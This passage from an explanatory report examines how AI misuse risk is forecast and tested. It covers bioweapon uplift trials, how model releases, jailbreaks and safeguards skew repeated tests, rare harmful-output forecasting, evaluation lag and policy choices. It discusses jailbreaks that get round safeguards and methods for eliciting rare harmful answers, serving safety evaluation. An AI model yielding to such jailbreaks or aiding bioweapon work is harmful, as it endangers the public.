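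The model's AI scenario involves a much larger change than the trial found, because the graduates' success rate rises from 1% to 11%. Even so, that change alone doesn't take the risk to 1.0%. Righetti also raises several other inputs by judgement. Adding the changes one at a time gives:

| Change | Yearly risk |
|---|---|
| No AI | 0.15% |
| Science graduates' success rises from 1% to 11% | 0.47% |
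| PhDs' success rises from 20% to 40% | 0.58% |
| Others' success rises from 0.05% to 1% | 0.68% |
| Twice as many graduates and others try | 1.13% |

(The simulated figure is 1.05%.)

A trial of science graduates would measure only the first change, which accounts for about a third of the rise. Nearly half comes from the last, the assumption that more people will try once success is easier. The shares depend on the order in which the changes are applied, because the factors multiply. The assumption is plausible, and including it is better than leaving it out. But anyone who quotes the 1.0% as the consequence of a trial result is also relying on a guess about people's motives.

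The model and the Forecasting Research Institute's survey do agree that a fivefold uplift from AI would roughly double the risk. In the model, if everyone without a biology PhD became five times as likely to succeed in the laboratory and nothing else changed, the risk would rise from 0.15% to 0.30%. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the survey's respondents were answering a broader question that included accidents, and the two projects aren't independent. Righetti drew on an earlier survey by the same institute and was a senior author of the Active Site trial. Both estimates could leave out the same factor, and there is no epidemic to check either against.

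## When models, attackers and defences change between tests

An uplift trial can be out of date before its results appear. The novices in Active Site's trial did their laboratory work in the summer of 2025, and Anthropic released a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, before Hong and colleagues published the results in 2026. Repeating the trial with newer models would help, but if the results changed, researchers would still have to work out why.

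For *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation* (2026), Paskov, Wei and colleagues interviewed 16 people who had run such trials about what makes the trials difficult. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a proposed set of standards, summarises their answers: models change quickly, participants' habits shift, some people are much better at using AI than others, and it is hard to isolate a study from outside influences.

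A repeat may give a different result even if none of this has happened. The same standards note that when researchers repeat studies in the social and behavioural sciences with new participants, the effect is typically less than half as large as in the original. Striking results are often partly due to luck, which is unlikely to recur in a repeat. If an uplift ratio fell from 2 to 1.5 between two trials, that alone would not show that a new safeguard had worked.

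### What changes between two trials

Companies replace their models every few months, so an old result usually understates what the newest model could add. A trial that tested the old and new models on similar people would measure the difference, but only if the old model is still available. Active Site's AI group could choose among models from three companies, and recreating that choice would require all three to keep their 2025 models running. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological risk, notes that people may do better with several models because they can use one to check another. A company can also update its model during a trial, which makes the result an average over two versions. Fixing the version before the trial starts prevents this.

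Users also get better at using AI between tests, and the same model then gives them more uplift, so an early trial understates what it could do for practised users. Researchers could test this by giving an unchanged model to a new group of participants a year or two later, or by training a randomly chosen half of the participants. Most of the practitioners consulted for *STREAM (ChemBio)* thought that participants in safety tests should have some AI training or already know the tools.

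The comparison group's performance is harder to predict. People who have come to depend on AI may do worse without it, which raises the measured uplift. If participants have learned lasting skills from AI, or secretly use it during the trial, the measured uplift falls. For example, if 10% of people succeed without AI and 20% succeed with it, the true ratio of success rates is 2. If a quarter of the comparison group secretly uses AI, its success rate rises to 12.5% and the ratio falls to 1.6. Researchers can check for secret use by monitoring network traffic and asking participants afterwards, as Active Site did.

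METR found that many software developers held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. *Cyborg evals*, an essay prompted partly by that finding, proposes comparing people who use today's models with people who use the next generation. This is practical, but it measures only the improvement from one generation to the next. If four generations in a row each improve performance by a factor of 1.4, the total improvement is 3.8-fold, but a company that reacts only when a new model doubles performance would not react to any of them.

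Changes in safeguards can bias comparisons between tests in either direction. A model tested without safeguards one year and with them the next can appear to give less uplift even though it has become more capable. But if somebody publishes a jailbreak, a way of getting round the safeguards, after a trial, an unchanged product becomes more useful to attackers than it was in the trial. Testing every model with and without safeguards would separate the effect of its capability from the effect of its safeguards, but outside researchers need the developer's permission to use a version of a closed model without them.

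Attackers and defenders respond to each other, so their changes can cancel out. Suppose last year's hacking tools broke into a practice network 40% of the time, and this year's tools break into this year's network at the same rate. If last year's tools succeed only 20% of the time against this year's network, both the defences and the attackers have improved a lot, even though the overall success rate hasn't changed. An old success rate is too high for an attacker who hasn't adapted to new defences, and too low for one who has found a way round old ones. To measure changes in attack and defence separately, researchers need to keep copies of both the tools and the network.

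### When the warning prevents the harm

A forecast can also change the outcome it predicts. Suppose a security agency warns of a 30% chance of a major attack on hospitals, and the hospitals improve their defences, lowering the chance to 10%. After a hundred such warnings, there would be about ten attacks. Anyone scoring the warnings against the number of attacks would conclude that the agency had overstated the risk threefold, even though 30% would have been the correct probability if the hospitals had not acted.

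Averted harm therefore makes good warnings look exaggerated. A forecaster who was wrong can also say that the harm was averted, so the claim needs evidence. The best evidence would be a comparison between places that acted and places that didn't. For example, companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars fixing the millennium bug in old software, and little went wrong on 1 January 2000. Little went wrong in Italy or Russia either, where people had done much less, which suggests that some of the work was unnecessary. But those countries also depended less on computers and benefited from repairs that software companies had made elsewhere.

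The same problem would arise with hospitals. If those that ignored the warning suffered no more attacks than the others, the warning may have overstated the risk, or the well-defended hospitals may have deterred attackers from trying any hospital. If they suffered more, attackers may have moved on to them from better-defended hospitals. Blocked attempts are useful evidence because a defence that stopped 50 real intrusions clearly prevented something, whereas one that no attacker tested might have been unnecessary.

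Forecasts can also be self-fulfilling. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report on predictions of human-level AI, gives the example of Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles at a regular rate. It became a target for the whole chip industry because firms believed they would fall behind if they missed it. Likewise, publicity about how easy AI makes some kind of attack might encourage people who hadn't considered it to try. The forecast would then look more accurate than it would have without the publicity.

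### A forecast that can be repeated

Some forecasts about AI avoid all these difficulties because researchers can freeze the model and repeat the same test as often as they like. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) addresses the difference in scale between testing and public use. A developer might test a model on a thousand harmful requests before release, but the public may then send it billions of requests a day, so a request that almost never works could still succeed eventually.

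The method first estimates each request's elicitation probability, which is the chance that the model responds to it in the harmful way. Researchers can do this without waiting for a harmful answer, because a language model calculates a probability for every possible next word. They can use those probabilities to work out the chance of a particular sentence, even if it is one in a million.

The next step is to look only at the most dangerous requests. Let *Q*(*n*) be the elicitation probability that one request in *n* exceeds. Jones and colleagues found that it approximately follows

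−ln *Q*(*n*) = *c* × *n*^(−*k*)

where *c* and *k* are constants that they estimated from the ten most dangerous requests in the test. In this hypothetical example, the researchers have tested 1,000 requests and want to know about 100,000:

| Most dangerous request in | Chance of a harmful answer | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Measured |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Measured |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 | Forecast |
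| 100,000 | 1 in 60 | Forecast |

Between the two measured rows, the number of zeros falls by a third, from six to four. Under the formula, it keeps falling by a third with every tenfold increase in requests, to 2.67 and then 1.78, which gives the last two rows. So a model that looked safe in testing could show a serious weakness once enough people use it.

To check the method, the team had an AI model write 100,000 requests for information about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. The team then used small sets of requests to forecast the risk for larger ones. When it used 900 requests to forecast the risk for 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the measured risk 86% of the time.

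This is real validation because it compares many forecasts with known outcomes and a baseline, but the 86% comes from a favourable case. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* reports that 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten across all combinations of test size, deployment size and model. The average miss was 1.7 powers of ten, or about 50-fold, compared with 2.4 powers of ten for a simpler statistical method. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the 28% that missed by more than a factor of ten must have missed by at least 3,000-fold on average. Most of these errors concerned tiny probabilities, so they may not matter much in practice. But even an error of a factor of ten can matter a great deal, because a forecast of 1% could then mean a true risk of 0.1% or 10%.

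The direction of the errors also matters, because an underestimate could lead a company to release a dangerous model. The method gave an underestimate 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler one.

Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, a summary for general readers, also reports that the method chose the better of two models for finding weaknesses 79% of the time "in settings where the choice is important". Across all settings it was right 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always making the more common choice.

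The experiment shows that researchers can extrapolate from a few requests to many when the model and the source of the requests stay the same. Jones and colleagues explicitly assumed that both would. Their simulated attackers didn't learn from failed attempts, but a real attacker would rephrase a request that failed. The largest tests covered hundreds of thousands of requests, so a forecast for billions would extrapolate several thousandfold beyond the range the team checked. A new model has its own weaknesses, so a developer has to measure its elicitation probabilities from scratch.

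The forecasts also cover only the early steps between capability and damage. Most of the tests measured the chance that a model would produce one specific sentence or keyword, rather than whether the whole answer would help anybody. They didn't measure how many people would ask, whether those people could have found the same information with a search engine, or what they would do next. Even if a forecast of harmful answers is accurate, a forecast of attacks based on it could therefore be very inaccurate.

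### Anchors, archives and expiry dates

Trials with people can't be repeated as exactly as this, but researchers can include the same older model in every trial as an anchor. Because that model doesn't change, any change in its result must come from the participants, the tasks, the grading or luck.

Anthropic's trials of bioweapon planning show why this helps. The figures come from the review by Vaccaro and colleagues:

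| Model | Uplift ratio, earlier trial | Uplift ratio, later trial |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2.1 | 1.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | not tested | 1.7 |
| Claude Opus 4 | not tested | 2.5 |

In the later trial, Sonnet 4 did slightly better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Opus 4 did 67% better. Measured against the earlier result for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Sonnet 4 would look worse than the old model (1.7 against 2.1), and Opus 4 would look only 19% better. The conclusion therefore depends on which result is used as the baseline, although some of these differences may be due to chance.

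The gain from one model generation to the next depends on the task, so each kind of task needs its own anchor. In another Anthropic test, on reconstructing a virus, the newer model, Opus 4, had a ratio of 1.82, which was 38% higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 1.32.

The main drawback of adding a group that uses an obsolete model is that the trial needs more participants. Two AI models are likely to differ less from each other than either does from no AI, and smaller differences take larger trials to detect. By the formula used earlier for the Active Site trial, about 80 people per group are enough to distinguish a success rate of 20% from one of 6.6%, but distinguishing 20% from 13% takes about 345. The company also learns nothing from the added group about the product it wants to release, so the expense is hard to justify to whoever is paying.

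Developers can withdraw a model they host, so an open-weight model is a more dependable anchor. Anyone can store a copy that nobody can change remotely. But such models may not represent the best closed ones. Researchers would also have to preserve the software around the model, including any search tools, and protect copies stripped of their safeguards. Paskov and colleagues point to two developments that would make this easier: shared libraries of standard tasks, and testing systems that record the exact version of everything a study used.

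Researchers can seal forecasts that might influence their own outcomes. A forecaster deposits her prediction with a third party, who records the date and opens it after the deadline. Nobody can then adjust the forecast to fit the result, and it can't influence attackers or other forecasters. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that national AI safety institutes run a secure register for trial plans, with restricted access and an independent review before data collection starts. This register could also hold forecasts. The third party has to publish how many forecasts it holds, or people could submit twenty and reveal only the ones that came true. A sealed warning can't help anyone prepare, so if the danger seems urgent, it is better to publish the warning and accept that it will be harder to score.

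An expiry condition would stop people from citing old results as if they were current. Researchers might report that mid-2025 models had little effect on novices, and that this finding lapses when a newer model scores well above those models on a relevant test. Such a condition is better than a fixed date because AI progress is uneven. Choosing the condition is difficult even for ordinary benchmarks. *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026) describes interviews with five safety benchmark developers about how they judge whether a test still measures what they intended, and who decides when to update it.

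Expired evidence still has some value, since a result from last year's model is usually a better starting point than none. Setting expiry dates too early could also mean that no trial is ever valid. Active Site's trial took more than a year, so under a six-month limit its results would have expired before anyone could read them.

Vaccaro and colleagues propose a way to fill the gaps between trials. Researchers would fit an equation that predicts uplift from benchmark scores:

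uplift = *β*₁ × score on test 1 + *β*₂ × score on test 2 + …

Each *β* measures how much the uplift changes when the score on that test changes. Researchers would then use a new model's scores to estimate its uplift quickly, and would run a human trial as an occasional spot check or when the estimate passed a danger level.

The idea is sensible, but there isn't enough data for it yet. The review by Vaccaro and colleagues lists only nine uplift ratios, from five studies with different tasks and participants. An equation with several benchmarks could fit those nine ratios well and still predict a tenth badly. The contrast between o3's virology score and the Active Site result suggests that the link between benchmark scores and laboratory work may be weak. Benchmarks also become uninformative once models do very well on them. Sarma and colleagues report that GPT-3 scored about 43% on the multiple-choice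 test MMLU in 2020 and GPT-4 86.4% in 2023, and that many leading models have since scored in the high 80s. The equation will predict similar uplift for models with similar scores.

If researchers spot-check the equation with human trials only when it predicts danger, they will catch its false alarms but miss the dangerous models it rated as safe. Some trials should therefore test models chosen at random, including ones that appear harmless.

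### How late an evaluation can be

Even a test that measures the right thing may detect danger too late. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) describes two ways testing can fail as AI improves. Tests can underestimate the danger by a growing amount, and they can be late to detect that a model has crossed a danger threshold. These failures are closely related. If the length of task that AI can complete doubles every seven months, a test that reports half the true length will detect the crossing seven months late, and one that reports a quarter will detect it fourteen months late.

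*On Forecasting Lags in AI Risk Evaluation* (Bova, 2025) simulates the delay using METR's data on the length of tasks that AI models can complete. It assumes that this length keeps doubling about every seven months and that evaluators test a new model every three months from 2025 to 2030. The evaluators should raise the alarm when a model can complete half of the tasks that take a skilled person about two weeks. In METR's data, a task that takes people twice as long costs about twice as much to run, so testing gets steadily more expensive. When money runs short, the evaluators drop the hardest tasks first.

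The result depends on how the evaluators add up the scores. One option is a weighted score, which gives more points for harder tasks. Suppose the easy tasks in a test are worth 1 point in total, the medium tasks 2 and the hard tasks 3, and the alarm sounds at 4 points. A model that solves all the easy and medium tasks and a third of the hard ones sets it off. If the evaluators can't afford to run the hard tasks, the highest possible score is 3, and the alarm will never sound however capable the model becomes. In Bova's simulation, the weighted score worked well only with close to a full budget. With smaller budgets, detection came late, and the alarm was increasingly likely not to sound at all before 2030.

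METR's method fits a curve to show how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer, then finds the task length at which that chance is 50%. It can estimate success on tasks that nobody ran, and it had no lag in the simulation even with large budget cuts. Bova recommends that more evaluators use the method.

That advice seems right for evaluators who know how hard their tasks are, but the simulation probably makes the curve look better than it would on real models. It generates each model's successes and failures from the same kind of curve that METR's method fits, so the method's main assumption is true by construction. Real models may be good at many short tasks and fail at long ones for a different reason, such as losing track of a plan. Bova also gave every simulated model the same slope, although slopes varied a lot in the real data. The reported lag is the median among the runs in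 which the alarm eventually sounded, so it leaves out the worst failures.

The study is about what AI can do alone. Uplift trials have further delays because researchers have to recruit participants, train them and wait for them to finish.

### Acting on forecasts nobody has validated

Governments and companies have to make decisions before most of these checks produce results. Narayanan and Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, argue that the forecasts available to decision-makers don't deserve much weight. Their 2024 essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* considers three ways to justify a probability: from similar past cases, from a tested theory, or from personal judgement. There are no past cases of AI causing human extinction and no tested theory of how likely it is, so forecasters have to rely on judgement. Nobody can measure how good anyone's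 judgement is about events this rare, so in their view a precise number only makes a guess look rigorous, and a government shouldn't restrict what people do because of it.

They were writing about extinction, but much of this applies to an AI-assisted epidemic. Sarma and colleagues add some support from a related field, citing an analysis of 95 predictions about the arrival of human-level AI. It found that experts' forecasts were indistinguishable from those of non-experts and from earlier failed predictions.

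The best reply is that only some misuse is a unique event. Cyber attacks happen constantly, trials can measure parts of the biological risk, and a decade without an attack can refute a forecast that is far too high. A government that does nothing is also relying on a judgement that the risk is too small to justify acting. Narayanan and Kapoor answer this last point by recommending measures that make sense over a wide range of risks, so choosing them doesn't require a precise probability.

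But someone has to work out how wide the range is, and explicit numbers are most useful for this. Suppose a safeguard costs $50 million a year and halves the chance of an epidemic that would do $100 billion of damage. It pays for itself if the yearly risk without it is above 0.1%. Two people who put that risk at 0.3% and 1.5% disagree fivefold, but both should support the safeguard. Someone who trusts the 0.006% estimate extrapolated from the record of terrorist attacks should oppose it. If all three had just called the risk "serious" or "low", nobody could have seen which disagreement affected the decision.

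Sarma and colleagues also argue for asking better questions, because a decision-maker can't learn from a forecast of a 20% chance whether any particular action would change that chance. In the example, if the safeguard reduced the risk by only 5% instead of by half, it would pay for itself only above a yearly risk of 1%. The person who puts the risk at 0.3% would then oppose it, and the debate should shift from the size of the risk to how well the safeguard works.

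The strongest objection to publishing such numbers is that people forget where they came from. Others dropped the qualifications on the Lugar survey's 70% as soon as they began to quote it. Even Murray and colleagues, who favour numerical models, warn that two methods can agree and both be wrong. An official who wants a particular policy can also choose the estimate that supports it, and a table of figures makes the choice look more scientific than it is. Publishing the range and assumptions with every number helps, but others can still leave them out.

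Supporters of precaution object that if nobody can validate a model of an attack that has never happened, as JASON argued, then demanding validation before acting means waiting for the attack. Waiting might be acceptable for a stolen database, because the victim can recover and others can learn from the theft, but not for an epidemic that kills millions. Sarma and colleagues, writing about human-level AI rather than misuse, draw a comparison with defence planning, in which officials prepare for plausible events that would have severe consequences without first agreeing how likely they are. They use an attack like 9/11 as an example of an event that deserves a plan even if it seems unlikely.

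Precaution alone doesn't settle how much to do. Planners can't prepare for every plausible disaster, so they still end up ranking them by likelihood. Precautions can also do harm. A rule that keeps biologists from using the best models might prevent an attack, but it might also delay a vaccine, so people can appeal to caution both for and against the rule.

Supporters can reply that the cheapest measures don't raise this problem. Screening orders for synthetic DNA makes an attack harder whether or not the attacker uses AI, and governments can relax the rules if they turn out to be unnecessary. Holding back a major model for a year costs much more and is hard to defend without at least a rough idea of whether the risk is above the break-even point. A government that imposes such a restriction should say at the start what evidence would end it. Otherwise it could keep the restriction indefinitely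 by citing the same lack of evidence it used to justify imposing it.
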